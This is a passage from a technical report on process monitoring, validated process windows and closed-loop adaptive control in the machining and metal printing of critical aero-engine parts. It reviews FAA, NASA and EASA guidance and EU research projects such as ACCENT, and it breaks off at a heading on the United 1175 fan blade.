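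Both alarms sound only after the power has stayed above the limit continuously for a set time, typically 0.5 to 1.0 seconds in hole-making, because electrical signals contain short spikes. In that time, a drill that turns 400 times a minute and advances 0.10 millimetres per turn makes about three to seven turns and goes 0.3 to 0.7 millimetres deeper. The red limit has to leave enough margin for this extra cutting. A disturbance that keeps ending before the delay is up never triggers the alarm.

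The limits also apply only to the conditions under which the company set them. Two machines of the same model can draw different amounts of power, so the company should normally set limits for each machine separately. A new drill geometry or cutting fluid requires new limits. The company should calibrate the monitor at least once a year and after any spindle maintenance, by fitting a brake to the spindle and comparing the readings over a range of loads.

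A power monitor barely works when a motor of more than 22 kilowatts drives a large gearbox and the hole being drilled in a nickel part is narrower than 7.6 millimetres, because the drilling uses only a small fraction of the total power. A company also should not rely on the monitor to decide when to replace drills, although an overworn drill will eventually set it off.

The association wants companies to keep the data from special cause events for the life of the part, and some also keep the peak power for every hole.

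### How the FAA uses the guidelines

Section 33.70, the rule on life-limited engine parts, requires a manufacturing plan but does not explain how to write one. The FAA covers this in a series of advisory circulars, which describe acceptable ways to comply, though not the only ones. *Guidance Material for Aircraft Engine Life-Limited Parts Requirements* (AC 33.70-1, 2009, amended 2017) has a chapter on defining the plan. AC 33.70-2 (2009) deals with surface damage in holes, and the association accepts its method as one way to decide which holes need monitoring.

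The newest circular, the FAA's AC 33.70-5, *Damage Tolerance of Axial Blade Slot Features in High-Energy Turbine Engine Rotors*, covers the slots that hold the blades and cites the 2022 revision of the guidelines. An engine maker that uses it calculates the probability that manufacturing or similar damage in the slots will break the disk during its published life. That probability must be no higher than 2 in 100,000.

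The engine maker can lower the calculated figure by earning credits for good manufacturing practices, such as process validation, process monitoring, cutting-fluid monitoring and automated edge finishing. It applies these credits as a reduction factor. If the calculation gave 6 in 100,000 and the credits came to a factor of five, the result would be 1.2 in 100,000 and the design would pass.

The association's team has described how it derived such credits from past incidents. It gave a fracture a weight of 1, a crack 0.1 and an anomaly without a crack 0.01. It multiplied each weight by the chance that fragments would escape the engine and divided the result equally among the measures that its experts thought might have prevented the incident. For example, a crack at the bottom of a slot, where fragments from a fracture would always escape, scores 0.1. If four measures might have prevented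 it, each gets 0.025.

The team added up the scores, scaled them so that process validation was worth five, a value from AC 33.70-2, and then adjusted the results in discussion. The credits therefore reflect the experts' judgement of what would have helped, and nobody has measured how many anomalies each measure prevents.

Under this circular, the FAA also requires process validation and a control plan, whether or not the company claims credit for them. Because the circular is guidance, the requirement binds only companies that choose its method. The FAA refers those companies to the guidelines for how to do the validation, so they use an industry document that is not FAA policy to help show compliance with an FAA rule.

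The FAA is cautious about inspection as a substitute. It warns that eddy current, dye and ultrasonic methods may be of very limited use for finding overheated or distorted metal in a new disk, because the metal has not yet cracked. A company that wants credit for such an inspection has to justify the method's ability to detect this damage.

### Adaptive machining

The association mentions, in the main text of its guidelines, adaptive control of cutting settings as a possible use of process monitoring. The conditions for this use are in the appendices and differ by operation.

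For turning, automatic adjustments must remain within the validated process envelope. The association acknowledges that this is complicated because a frozen process fixes the critical settings, while an adaptive machine varies them on purpose. The company therefore needs a strategy to ensure that "the full range of allowable process parameter adjustments" is validated and controlled. For milling, a machine may change its speed or feed to suppress vibration, but only within the validated limits. If it varies the feed to hold the power steady, the company must carefully consider the effect on surface condition throughout the range. These conditions apply whether a written rule or a learned model makes the adjustments.

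The advice on drilling is stricter. Asked whether the power monitor should manage speeds and feeds, the association says that "power monitors are not intended for adaptive machining" and that speeds and feeds should be fixed within validated limits. This suggests a broad objection to adjusting them during drilling, although the association may mean only that the monitor protecting the hole should not also control the drill. The drill that raised its feed from 0.10 to 0.12 because the spindle drew less power did what the association advises against. Since the appendix is not a formal recommendation, a company could still propose such a machine, but it would have to argue against its own industry's published view.

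The association does not explain its advice, but the method for setting limits suggests a reason. The baseline of 700 millivolts came from drilling at one feed, and cutting power rises roughly in proportion to the feed. At 0.13, a healthy drill might produce a signal of 910 millivolts, which is past the yellow limit. At 0.08, the signal might be 560, and an abnormal event would have to add 440 millivolts, rather than 300, to reach the red limit. A controller that slows the feed whenever the power rises can also keep a worn drill's signal below both limits. The company could vary the limits with the feed, much as some monitors for turning compare the signal with a profile that varies through the cut, but it would then have to show that the varying limits still protect the metal.

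The guidelines therefore permit adaptive machining in principle, at least for turning and milling, but they require a lot of testing. Part-specific validation is of little use, because specialists would have to evaluate every adjustment as a change. The company would need generic validation instead, and each setting that the controller can vary doubles the number of corners, or combinations of extreme settings. Varying feed, speed and cutting fluid pressure gives eight corners, and testing each with new and worn tools gives sixteen conditions. Two alloys and two hole depths would raise the total to 64, which would require 640 tests at ten fatigue specimens per condition. The company can run fewer tests by selecting the extremes that it expects to be worst, but it has to justify the selection.

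Companies can reduce the cost by letting the controller vary only one setting. In turning, this is usually the feed, because the depth of cut affects the shape of the part and the cutting speed directly affects tool wear. Commercial systems that adjust the feed on a lathe already exist, but the large surfaces that lathes cut are the hardest to validate with small specimens.

A narrow window also limits how much time a controller can save. In the drilling example, running constantly at the maximum feed of 0.13 would shorten the cutting by only 23 per cent. With 24 holes of about two minutes each, that saves about 11 minutes per disk.

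## Closed-loop machining and the ACCENT project

The guidelines allow a machine to change its own settings inside a validated window, but they do not explain how to build a window wide enough to be useful. European engine makers worked on this problem in ACCENT, an EU-funded research project that ran from July 2008 to May 2012, according to Up2Europe's *Adaptive Control of Manufacturing Processes for a New Generation of Jet Engine*. Rolls-Royce led a group of eight companies and six universities. The companies included MTU, Snecma, Avio and Volvo Aero, the company that had drilled the Pensacola hub.

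The ACCENT partners wanted to replace frozen settings with a multi-dimensional "approved process window", the term used in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. A closed-loop controller would keep the process inside that window by measuring the cut and correcting the settings during machining.

### What MANHIRP found out about damage

To set the limits of a process window, a company has to know which surfaces shorten a part's life. Much of the European evidence came from MANHIRP, an earlier project also led by Rolls-Royce that began in February 2001. Its researchers deliberately damaged test pieces of two disk alloys, recorded sensor signals during the cutting, inspected the pieces and then fatigue-tested them. The project aimed to cut the rate of disk bursts tenfold, according to CORDIS's *Integrating process controls with manufacturing to produce high integrity rotating parts*.

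Richard Corran of Rolls-Royce presented results to the American rotor committees near the end of the project. Corran (2005), in *MANHIRP Integrating Process Controls with Manufacturing to Produce High Integrity Rotating Parts*, distinguished two kinds of damage that often occur together in drilled titanium: an amorphous layer, which is a thin skin where heat and deformation have destroyed the normal grains, and a zone of bent grains. The loss of fatigue life correlated more closely with the depth of the amorphous layer than with the total depth of damage. Bent grains alone may have increased only the scatter in fatigue life and not changed the average, but Corran thought there was too little evidence to be certain, and all these tests were run at a single stress level.

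The damage also varied along the hole. In one set of measurements, its total depth was greatest near the drill's entry, but the amorphous layer, the more harmful kind of damage, was thickest near the exit. A metallurgist who sectioned only the entry end would have underestimated that layer's thickness.

Turning gave less clear results. In the nickel alloy Inconel 718, eight combinations of cutting conditions, half of them with worn tools, distorted the metal to a depth of at most 0.02 millimetres and did not significantly reduce fatigue life. The researchers planned a second batch under conditions well beyond industrial practice to produce enough damage to test. In titanium, they tested 96 turned specimens and found that cracks in the undamaged ones, and in some of the damaged ones, had started at the specimen's edges instead of on the turned surface. After they chamfered the edges and polished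 the corners, undamaged specimens lasted longer. The first batch had therefore understated the fatigue life of an undamaged surface and could have hidden the effect of surface damage. Generic validation relies on small specimens of this kind, so the same mistake could lead to the wrong limits for a validated window.

MANHIRP also tested what sensors could detect. Dražen Veselovac, an engineer at RWTH Aachen University, describes the main results in a review for the FAA. When a drill's cutting edge chipped, the feed force, which pushes the drill into the metal, dropped suddenly and in proportion to the area that had broken away. In *Development of a Process-Monitoring Strategy for Drilling and Broaching Operations*, Veselovac (2017) reports the same effect in titanium and in Inconel 718, with different drills and settings. Acoustic emission, the ultrasonic vibration that cutting sends through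 the machine, was normally strongest around 100 kilohertz, and disturbances added signals around 250 kilohertz.

Most factories did not use such methods. Veselovac (2009) told the FAA in *Presentation of Project Content* that the systems in use applied simple limits, which failed to detect the anomalies MANHIRP had identified. Makers of critical engine parts often regarded monitoring as a burden.

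### The case against freezing the settings

Cutting conditions vary even when the machine settings are fixed. In one of the Aachen experiments, optical fibres measured the temperature beside an 8-millimetre drill as it cut a hole 25 millimetres deep in titanium. The speed and feed stayed constant, yet the highest reading rose from about 570 °C near the top of the hole to about 730 °C near the bottom. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on ACCENT lists other things that can vary in a frozen process: metal properties, the stiffness of the part and its fixture, tool quality, coolant flow, and the people involved. Manufacturers allow for this variation by cutting slowly and replacing tools early.

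The partners estimated that one tooling change, such as fitting a cutting insert with a different edge shape, could cost about EUR 135,000. If a company kept improving every feature of a component, perhaps every two years, the total cost over the component's manufacturing life could reach EUR 13.5 million. That equals a hundred such changes, for example ten features each changed every two years for twenty years. Validating a new method could easily take two to four years.

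The ACCENT companies also estimated that machining ran at about 60 per cent of what it could achieve, and concluded that manufacturers could save 40 per cent of the cost of making critical parts. A job done at 60 per cent of full speed would take 40 per cent less time at full speed, but this applies only to cutting time. The forging, inspections and set-up would cost the same. These are the project's own estimates, and the companies had an interest in a large figure because they were arguing for the research.

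The proposed remedy also suits the tooling example poorly, because a controller that varies the cutting speed does not by itself remove the need to validate a new insert. It would help only if the company could show that the old window still applied to the new tool, for instance because the sensor signals and resulting surfaces stayed the same.

### How the partners built a window

ACCENT covered turning, milling, drilling and broaching in two nickel alloys, Inconel 718 and Udimet 720, and two titanium alloys, Ti-6-4 and Ti-6-2-4-6. The universities did most of the cutting, using industrial machine tools and production-standard metal so that the results would apply in the factories. The broaching trials took place at the companies because no university had a suitable machine.

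For each combination of process and alloy, the researchers first ran tools until the tools wore out or failed. They then cut test pieces over a range of settings with sensors running, and examined each surface for roughness, grain structure and residual stress. Every trial therefore yielded linked data on the cutting parameters, the sensor signal features and the condition of the surface, which the partners stored in a shared database at three levels of detail. The simplest level recorded only whether a surface was acceptable, the next linked signal features to surface measurements, and the last kept the raw signals so that a specialist could repeat the analysis.

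The partners then set limits on each axis of the window. They knew some limits in advance, such as the cutting speed below which the surface becomes too rough. They had to find others, such as the speed at which the metal overheats, by cutting at higher speeds and examining the results in the laboratory.

They tried several ways to explore the range without testing every combination. One was the Péclet number, which compares how fast the cut moves with how fast heat spreads through the metal. In its usual form it is

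Péclet number = cutting speed × chip thickness ÷ thermal diffusivity.

Doubling the speed and halving the chip thickness leaves the number the same, so the two cuts should heat the metal similarly. A trial of one therefore gives some evidence about the other.

This window includes sensor features, whereas the one in the American guidelines limits only the settings. A window of settings alone has to be safe for the most worn tool that production allows. If the window also includes a force reading, the company can permit a high speed while the force is low and forbid it once the force has risen. The permitted region becomes larger, but its safety depends on the sensor as well as on the limits.

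In one combination of process and alloy, cutting edges chipped or broke during the window trials. The partners attributed this mostly to poor tool quality, stopped the tests and left them out when they set the window. That is reasonable for describing normal cutting, but it means the window held no information about what the sensors show when a tool breaks, a gap that matters for accidents like Pensacola. The partners also acknowledged that they had not designed the trials to provoke anomalies, so they might not find the link between an anomaly and its cause.

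### The loop on a production machine

One partner installed the full control loop on a production machine for a milling and drilling process. The controller regulated the feed force by changing the cutting speed. The aim was to raise productivity while keeping the surface within the window.

The loop depends on a relationship that engineers cannot take from a handbook. A drill manufacturer's standard formula gives the feed force as

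feed force = 0.5 × specific cutting force × (drill diameter ÷ 2) × feed × sin(setting angle),

where the specific cutting force is a property of the metal and the setting angle describes the drill's edge. The formula contains no cutting speed. In drilling trials on a nickel alloy, Veselovac found that speed had a strong effect on the feed force, especially at the higher feed, and that the measured forces were much higher than the calculated ones. A company that wants to steer the force through the speed therefore has to measure the relationship for its own tool and alloy.

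It also has to measure the force. Laboratories use dynamometers, sensitive plates or holders that sit close to the cut, but these are expensive and can change how the machine behaves. The power of the motor that advances the drill is easier to measure, but Veselovac found that it was not comparable to the feed force. The ACCENT partners had to rework their entire control strategy to run with the commercial monitoring system on the production machine.

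The ACCENT team compared the adaptive process with the existing one by measuring tool wear and roughness and by examining the surface layers under a microscope. The final report does not list fatigue tests among these comparisons or give the size of the productivity gain. CORDIS's *Aero engine components* mentions lower costs, better quality and a successful demonstration in Inconel 718, also without figures. The demonstration shows that the loop could run on a factory machine, but it is weak evidence that disks made this way would last as long as disks made by the frozen process.

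### What the partners could not settle

The hardest task was agreeing on what counts as an acceptable surface. The partners surveyed the companies' specifications, expecting to derive common limits from them, but first had to agree on which features and anomalies to count, how to inspect for each one, and what value of each was acceptable. They added a task to the project, produced a common list of features and anomalies, and defined a minimum set of examinations for every trial. They defined acceptable windows for each process and alloy, but described the work as more complex than expected.

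A control loop's other limits depend on the limit set for the surface. If one company accepts a distorted layer 0.01 millimetres thick and another accepts 0.02, the same trials give them different process windows. The companies also calculated part lives differently and applied different treatments after machining, such as shot peening, which bombards the surface with small beads to put it into compression. One company therefore could not simply adopt a window that another had validated.

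The partners had also planned to start from a key feature such as roughness and relate it to the cutting conditions, but they later agreed that this did not match real conditions. Veselovac's review gives a good reason to distrust roughness in particular. A worn drill in Inconel 718 rubbed the wall until it was shiny, and the roughness values looked very good.

Laboratory results were also hard to transfer to the factory. A university can hold most conditions steady during a few dozen trials, but some factory conditions occur too rarely to study and others have not been identified. The partners tried to make the results transferable by converting them to physical quantities, such as temperature and cutting force per unit area. They discussed the remaining uncertainties in writing but did not resolve them.

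The original plan put the demonstrators in the companies' own plants. During the second period the partners decided to also accept demonstrators at university laboratories, because some of the factory installations would have greatly extended the schedule. They argued that the university demonstrators ran on industrial machines and gave very similar results, so moving them to the plants would add nothing scientifically. But for a regulator that move mattered most, because approval covers a process as a particular company runs it.

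The partners also hoped for a common standard. They presented the project to the engine certification team of the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which declined to certify generic manufacturing sequences for critical engine parts and did not ask for an ACCENT standard. It would instead deal with each company's strategy case by case. EASA did want to receive the results and take part in later work on adaptive machining. A single company could still seek approval using its own window and its own evidence, but companies could not expect to share the cost of validation through a common document.

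### What reached production

The companies mostly adopted the monitoring but not the adaptive control. ACCENT's published table of each partner's practice before and after the project lists no adaptive control in production. MTU extended monitoring from hole-making to the drilling, milling and broaching of newly designed parts. Snecma extended it to some turning operations, and Volvo Aero began monitoring tool life in broaching and coolant in turning. Rolls-Royce already required monitoring for deep holes in critical parts and listed the same requirement afterwards.

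Veselovac's study for the FAA supports the same conclusion. All eight engine makers surveyed wanted the system to give a warning when a special cause event occurred, stop machining immediately and withdraw the tool. Five also wanted it to be able to modify cutting parameters. But using it to optimise the process or tool life was, in Veselovac's words, "not possible because the process is frozen". The report was published in 2017 but has a 2013 report number, so the survey may be several years older than the publication date.

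Another obstacle, according to the same study, is that some industry standards require the monitoring system to work independently of the machine's main controller and not to use the controller's internal values. A company that adds an adaptive loop would then need a separate monitor for it.

None of these accounts identifies a certified part made with the ACCENT loop. One may exist, since companies rarely publish the details of their processes, but the evidence suggests that the idea did not become normal practice for critical rotating parts.

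Adaptive control has done better where manufacturers can measure the property they want to control. A parallel EU project, ADACOM, ran from 2008 to 2012 with partners such as Daimler, Fiat, Bosch and the printing-press maker Heidelberger Druckmaschinen. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on ADACOM describes ten industrial demonstrators, including one for milling truck engine blocks from a different grade of iron on an existing production line. Some of its control strategies cut a part, measured it, changed the settings and cut again until the result matched the target. An engine maker cannot do this with the surface condition of a disk it intends to sell, so ACCENT's loop had to regulate a substitute, the feed force, and rely on earlier trials to link that force to the condition of the metal.

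The gains also depend on the job. *Adaptive control systems for machining* (2014) reports that published studies of older systems found productivity increases of roughly 20 to 80 per cent in rough cutting, with the largest gains where the depth of cut varied widely. Drilling the same hole 24 times in one disk offers much less variation to exploit than cutting a rough block to shape. Vendors sell adaptive control systems for hard aerospace alloys. Modern Machine Shop's *Tool monitoring smooths low rpm cuts in hard aerospace materials* describes one that finds the best power load for a tool and adjusts the feed to maintain it, which is close to the written rule in the drilling example.

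### Learned models that choose the settings

Some ACCENT partners were already fitting models to their data. A Slovak university used neural networks to predict tool wear and surface roughness in drilling, milling and turning. A French university used principal component analysis, a statistical method that reduces many related signals to a few combined ones, to build an adaptive controller for milling Inconel 718. The next steps were to adapt the controller to an industrial environment and test it there, so it was still a laboratory system when the project ended.

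More recent research gives the model a larger role. In a TU Darmstadt project, a learned module receives signals from the machine and from added sensors and optimises the cutting settings in a near-real-time loop. A German project that ran from 2020 to 2025 aimed to correct shape errors in five-axis milling with machine learning. According to DFG's *Machine learning methods for adaptive process planning of 5-axis milling*, it also aimed to find out whether a model can transfer what it has learned between parts, tools and machines, which is ACCENT's transfer problem applied to a learned model. *Machine learning enables roughness-driven inverse design of milling processes*, a 2026 paper, covers calculating the milling settings from a desired roughness.

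The engine makers ITP and Avio, both former ACCENT partners, have also joined such work. EIT Manufacturing's *Automation of Visual Inspection and Finishing Processes for Aero-engines* announced a project with them to bring closed-loop control and machine learning into finishing and inspection. These are research and development projects, and they are far from producing a certified disk whose cutting speed was chosen by a learned model.

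Shape and roughness are useful targets for a model because a laboratory can measure them cheaply on every test piece, which yields plenty of training data. They are not sufficient on their own for a critical rotating part, since even the damaged Pensacola hole met its finish requirement. A model optimised for the smoothest wall may also select high speed and low feed, one of the adverse corners of a drilling window. A useful experiment on a disk alloy would compare the learned controller with the frozen process on sectioned surfaces and fatigue life as well as on roughness and cutting time.

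ACCENT's data triple has the right form for training such a model, with the settings and signal features as inputs and the surface condition as the output. However, the output is hard to obtain, since a metallurgist must cut up a piece of metal for every example. The ACCENT trials also did not try to produce the most important examples, those with rare damage.

MTU, RWTH Aachen and the Fraunhofer Institute for Production Technology are now working on this link directly. Meurer, Kelliger and colleagues (2025), in *ManuSafeNextGen*, are developing models that use the machining conditions to predict surface condition point by point along a disk's contour, for turning, broaching and grinding. They plan to couple the models to a "soft sensor", software that uses measurable signals to estimate a quantity it cannot measure directly, and to build a digital record of each component from the results.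 A manufacturer could then judge a disk's surface without cutting up the disk. The 2025 paper presents the method and is the first in a series that will report the results over several years. To check the predictions, the researchers will still have to section real parts, including some with damage that a normal process almost never produces.

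## Monitoring and correcting printed metal parts during the build

Metal printing, or additive manufacturing, builds a part by melting metal a little at a time. In powder-bed printing, the machine spreads a thin layer of metal powder, melts the areas that belong to the part with a laser or electron beam, then lowers the platform by one layer and repeats. In directed-energy deposition, a moving nozzle feeds wire or powder into a small pool of metal that a laser, electron beam or electric arc keeps molten. Both methods create the material along with the shape, so a manufacturer cannot test the part's metal before shaping it, as it can test the forging for a fan disk before drilling. The strength of a printed part depends on how each small region melted and cooled and how the layers above reheated it. Drilling can damage only the layer near the surface, but a printing fault can leave a pore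 or an unmelted gap anywhere inside the part.

Building in layers also lets sensors record the inside of a part before the next layer covers it. Engineers use these data to flag drift or odd events for later review, to support accepting the part as sound, or to let the machine adjust its laser power or speed during the build. A sensor error matters more in the last two uses. If a company only monitors the process, the final inspection can still catch an event the sensors missed. If it accepts parts on the sensor data, a missed event may send a bad part to the customer. If the machine corrects itself, a false reading can spoil metal that would have been sound.

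SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to In Situ Process Monitoring* (ARP7065) sorts monitoring systems into seven levels numbered 0 to 5, apparently counting Levels 2-A and 2-B separately. A Level 0 system monitors only the machine's inputs. A Level 5 system finds a flaw during the build and corrects it without human help. The scale describes what a system can do, but a company still has to show how reliably the system does it.

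### What the sensors can and cannot see

*Assessment and Usage of In-Situ Monitoring Data* (Sprayberry, Butcher and Dehoff, 2024), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reviews the sensors available for directed-energy deposition. It finds that no single signal, read by a single algorithm, will reveal every anomaly that turns into a defect. Visible-light cameras measure the shape of the molten pool and the thickness of a layer well, while infrared cameras are better for temperature. Cracks are more likely to form as the metal cools, after the pool has moved on, so a camera that follows the pool may miss them. The paper also concludes that companies need to qualify both the sensors and the software that interprets their signals.

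The simplest use of monitoring data is to help explain a defect that an inspection has already found. In one case, a laboratory deposited a metal can from wire, and an inspection after the build found a leak. Its researchers then went back to the thermal images of the molten pool, where they could see pores forming, to understand how the leak had started.

A trial at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center shows why accepting parts on this evidence is harder. *In Situ Monitoring for Defect Detection and Certification of AM*, by Duquette, Lanigan and Mavo, describes how engineers planted flaws in powder-bed samples by turning the laser off, or setting it too low or too high, in small circular areas. The flaws were two to seven layers (0.08 to 0.28 millimetres) thick. A camera system recorded every layer. The engineers then scanned the finished samples with X-ray computed tomography (CT), which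 produces a three-dimensional image, and cut some of them up slice by slice.

In a sample with skipped layers, the camera images showed the flaws forming as designed. There were nine flaws at each thickness. Slicing the finished metal revealed none of the flaws two layers thick, two at three layers, two at four, seven at five, seven at six and all nine at seven. The engineers concluded that the molten pool was deep enough to melt loose powder left in the layers below, so the build had healed most of the thin flaws. The CT scan found only one flaw, while slicing found 27.

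A company could therefore have rejected sound metal by relying on the camera alone, or accepted flawed metal by relying on the scan. The trial was also an easy test of the camera, because the engineers knew where the flaws were and switching off the laser leaves an obvious gap. It did not establish a probability of detection, the chance that a method finds a flaw of a given size, which the engineers listed as future work. They planned a second build with flaws 8 to 14 layers thick.

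### NASA's conditions for accepting parts

NASA's *Additive Manufacturing Requirements for Spaceflight Systems* (2021), usually cited as NASA-STD-6030, applies to hardware for crewed spacecraft. Airliner parts do not have to meet it, but it is unusually explicit about monitoring. The 2021 text is still current, as NASA's *6000* series list shows no changes to it. NASA also revalidated the companion standard on printing equipment unchanged in January 2026 (NASA, 2026).

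NASA lets a company use passive monitoring, which observes the build without altering it, as a quantitative measure of part quality, but the company must first qualify the system as it would any other inspection method. It must understand the physics behind the signal and prove that the signal is causally linked to a defined process fault, because a mere correlation could fail when the part's shape changes. It must also show how reliably the system detects that fault. Under the standard, even a qualified system can only complement inspection of the finished part and cannot "at this time" completely replace it.

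According to Duquette and colleagues, a company that qualifies monitoring to judge parts must investigate every indication, and cannot dismiss one as a false alarm without proof. A company that uses the same camera only to watch for drift has more freedom. NASA encourages watching for drift even without qualification, partly because inspectors can use the data to decide where to look.

Monitoring could fill a gap in NASA's other controls. For its most critical classes of part, NASA requires at least six tensile test specimens in each build that a company evaluates individually, plus samples for examining the metal's structure. These specimens can reveal a problem that affects the whole build, such as degraded powder, but according to the standard they cannot necessarily reveal a local or intermittent loss of control. A brief fault in one corner of the part may leave every specimen sound,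 the same sampling weakness as at Pensacola.

### The locked build

Correcting the build is harder to reconcile with NASA's approach, which depends on a process that does not change. The company must list and fix the variables known to influence the build, such as powder, gas flow, beam power, speed, tool path and the pauses between layers. The list applies to one machine, identified by its serial number, and includes its firmware and software versions. If a file holds the settings, the company records the file's cryptographic hash, a code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone edits them. It then prints a trial part, examines it and holds a readiness review. After that, the whole process is fixed, and only the engineering organisation responsible for the part may approve a change.

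The standard excludes closed-loop control unless NASA has approved a tailored requirement in advance. The passage it cites for a discussion of the concerns only states the exclusion. Duquette and colleagues explain that NASA's qualification logic assumes a locked process, so changing parameters in real time needs a new approach. They also say that a company would have to understand how the sensor's indication relates to the defect before relying on that indication. Closed-loop control also requires knowing whether the controller's change will fix the problem.

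NASA does allow a company to define some parameters as a documented range to accommodate variations from earlier steps, similar to a validated window in machining. However, the exclusion covers any feedback that dynamically alters the parameters, so on a plain reading a controller would need approved tailoring even if it stayed inside the range.

The wording of the exclusion leaves some room for interpretation. If the beam's actual power drops because a component has aged, and the machine raises the electrical input to restore the fixed value, the controller is holding a parameter constant. A machine that chooses a new power because the part has become hot is changing the parameter. The exclusion is clearly meant for the second case, and applying it to the first would make little sense.

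### Why deposition may need a closed loop

At joint FAA and EASA workshops on additive manufacturing, a working group of regulators, manufacturers and equipment suppliers discusses monitoring. *Developing a 5 Year Plan to Allow EASA / FAA acceptance* (Lartategui Atela and Rott, 2024), written by engineers from ITP Aero and MTU Aero Engines, reports the group's conclusions from the September 2024 meeting. Both companies had taken part in ACCENT. The group expected closed-loop control to be necessary for directed-energy deposition and thought it might be an improvement for laser powder-bed printing.

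The slides do not include the reason, but it is probably heat. Sprayberry and colleagues describe how the peak temperature rises from layer to layer as the part accumulates heat, which can change the part's final dimensions. Conditions in the metal can drift even at constant laser power, as they did in the Aachen drilling experiment.

This puts the working group in conflict with NASA's standard, which allows deposition from wire or powder even for its most critical class of part, but only without feedback. A company can partly avoid the conflict by programming the correction in advance. It could lower the power by a set amount every ten layers, or add a fixed pause to let the part cool, and lock that schedule. This works as long as every part heats up the same way, but not if one build runs hotter than the others, for example because the cooling gas flow has fallen.

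### How much testing could monitoring replace?

The working group left open how many inspections and destructive tests a company could drop if it monitored the build, what evidence would justify dropping them, and whether mechanical testing could be eliminated. It also noted that it needed to address the consequences of a false negative, where the monitor passes a bad part.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 part in 200 contains a harmful flaw and that the final inspection catches 80 per cent of these flaws. One part in 1,000 then leaves the factory with a harmful flaw. Adding a monitor that catches 95 per cent, and makes its errors independently of the inspection, lowers the figure to 1 in 20,000. If the company then drops the inspection because the monitor is better, the figure rises to 1 in 4,000. That is still better than the inspection alone, but five times worse than using both. The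 company also loses its main way of discovering that the monitor has stopped working.

Dropping mechanical tests raises a different problem, because they detect different flaws than a camera does. A camera can detect a spot where the powder failed to melt, but it may miss chemical changes in reused powder, which can weaken the whole part and which a tensile test might reveal. A company with a long record of stable results could make a stronger case for testing fewer specimens than for testing none.

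The regulators at the meeting wanted companies to develop monitoring for more critical parts and to support it with properly correlated data. The manufacturers said they could not share their proprietary monitoring methods, but offered to share lessons learned and perhaps take part in a demonstration. This makes a common standard harder to write, because the most useful evidence belongs to individual companies.

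ARP7068, a companion to the ARP7065 scale, is meant to give companies a framework for using monitoring to show that a process is under control and its output is acceptable, with guidance on calibrating and qualifying the system and analysing how it could fail. The group hoped to put the standard to a vote by the end of 2024, but it was still in progress when EASA (2025) announced the October 2025 workshop in Cologne. EASA described the group's aim in more ambitious terms than NASA would use, as enabling monitoring "to replace or supplement conventional inspections" for critical parts. It listed reliability requirements and barriers to data sharing among the topics still under discussion.

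According to a guide from the standards body ASTM, currently the only well-established procedures for using monitoring in certification are those that individual companies and institutions use internally. The FAA says the next joint workshop will be in February 2027.

### EASA's policy for less critical parts

EASA has moved faster on parts whose failure would do little harm. Its certification memorandum CM-S-008 describes what it expects from companies seeking approval for printed parts. Issue 3 appeared in April 2021, and EASA published a draft of Issue 4 for comment in May 2024. The draft sorts parts into four classes by the consequence of failure, from A, where it could be catastrophic, to D, where it has no effect on safety, and these letters do not match NASA's.

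According to EASA's September 2024 slides, the new policy on approving parts applies only to classes C and D, where a failure has at most minor effects. The draft discusses more critical parts as background, but explicitly not as policy. For classes C and D, a company can ask for approval as a minor change, even the first time it uses printing for a class D part. It must tell EASA its plans, explain how the printing process differs from its existing ones, and justify the classification, taking into account that a poor process could produce a weak part that breaks off the aircraft.

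EASA expects companies to gain experience with such parts before they move to critical ones. This cautious approach gives them little experience with monitoring, because a part with no effect on safety rarely justifies an expensive sensor system. Parts with internal passages that inspectors cannot reach would benefit most from monitoring, but they may well fall into the classes for which EASA has yet to write a policy. EASA planned to publish Issue 4 by early 2025, but the announcement for the October workshop still described the revision as pending.

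### Freezing a deposited part

The most detailed aviation advice on critical parts comes from an industry document, the Aerospace Industries Association's *Recommended Guidance for Certification of AM Components* (2025), which covers both powder-bed printing and deposition. The FAA took part in the work, though the conclusions are not necessarily its own. A different group wrote the machining guidelines.

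Suppose a company wants to build a titanium bracket by depositing wire with a laser, the kind of process for which GKN Aerospace gained its Nadcap accreditation. The company first identifies the key process variables, those that noticeably affect the finished metal. A typical experiment varies eight to ten settings at once. The company also needs to know what the machine actually delivers, which can differ from what the program commands. In one of the association's examples, engineers run several builds at the same commanded laser power, measure the actual power with a meter, and find that the metal's strength varies with the measured power. They then set limits on the actual power.

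The company next tests the extremes of each variable's range, as it would for a machining window. It qualifies the machine, and then demonstrates over several builds that the process gives repeatable parts. The company then fixes the wire specification, tool path, software, machine configuration and later heat treatment for that machine. Only the key variables can vary, each within its tested range. A second machine of the same model needs its own qualification.

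The association does not forbid the company from using a controller to lower the laser power as the bracket heats up. It expects feedback to reduce development time and increase the number of good parts, but it advises caution because "the means for validating such a system is quite challenging". It describes current practice as mostly passive monitoring followed by inspection after the build.

Suppose the company has validated laser powers from 3.0 to 4.0 kilowatts for the bracket. A power of 3.0 kilowatts may work well near the top of a hot part but fail to melt the wire fully into a cold first layer. The controller is supposed to avoid using low power on cold metal, but a faulty temperature sensor that reads too high would cause it to do so. The company therefore has to test low power on cold metal and high power on hot metal. If the bracket is sound in both cases, a sensor failure does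 little harm. Otherwise, the safety of the part depends on the sensor, and the company has to show that the machine will detect the failure and stop.

Feedback control also weakens the evidence from test specimens. A small specimen built beside the bracket heats and cools at a different rate, so the controller would vary the power differently for it. NASA notes that deposition already makes it difficult to build specimens with the same thermal history as the part, and suggests cutting them from extra material at the part's ends. With feedback control, the company would also have to compare the power records of the specimen and the part.

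The association's rules on changes also apply to the controller's software. The company that holds the design approval decides whether a change to the fixed process needs the agreement of manufacturing, engineering or the regulator. The company must requalify the machine after moving it or after a software update that could affect a key variable. Requalification involves checking the calibration, repeating the standard verification build and possibly repeating part of the bracket's own qualification. A new version of a learned controller would presumably require requalification, so a controller that changed during every build would require it every time.

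The company could get some of the benefit without these problems by using feedback only during development. It could let the controller find a good power for each layer of the bracket, average the results over several builds, and lock that schedule for production. Every production bracket would then get the same sequence of powers, which the company could validate like any other fixed setting. A passive monitor could flag any build that ran unusually hot.

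## Inspection by learned software and the United 1175 fan blade

Someone has to interpret the images of a part, whether a camera takes them during printing or a scanner takes them afterwards. Companies are beginning to use software trained on earlier inspections for part of this work. In the best-documented failure at this step, people misread images of the cracked United 1175 fan blade. The error happened during overhaul, not manufacturing, and involved no learned software.

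### A crack recorded as paint

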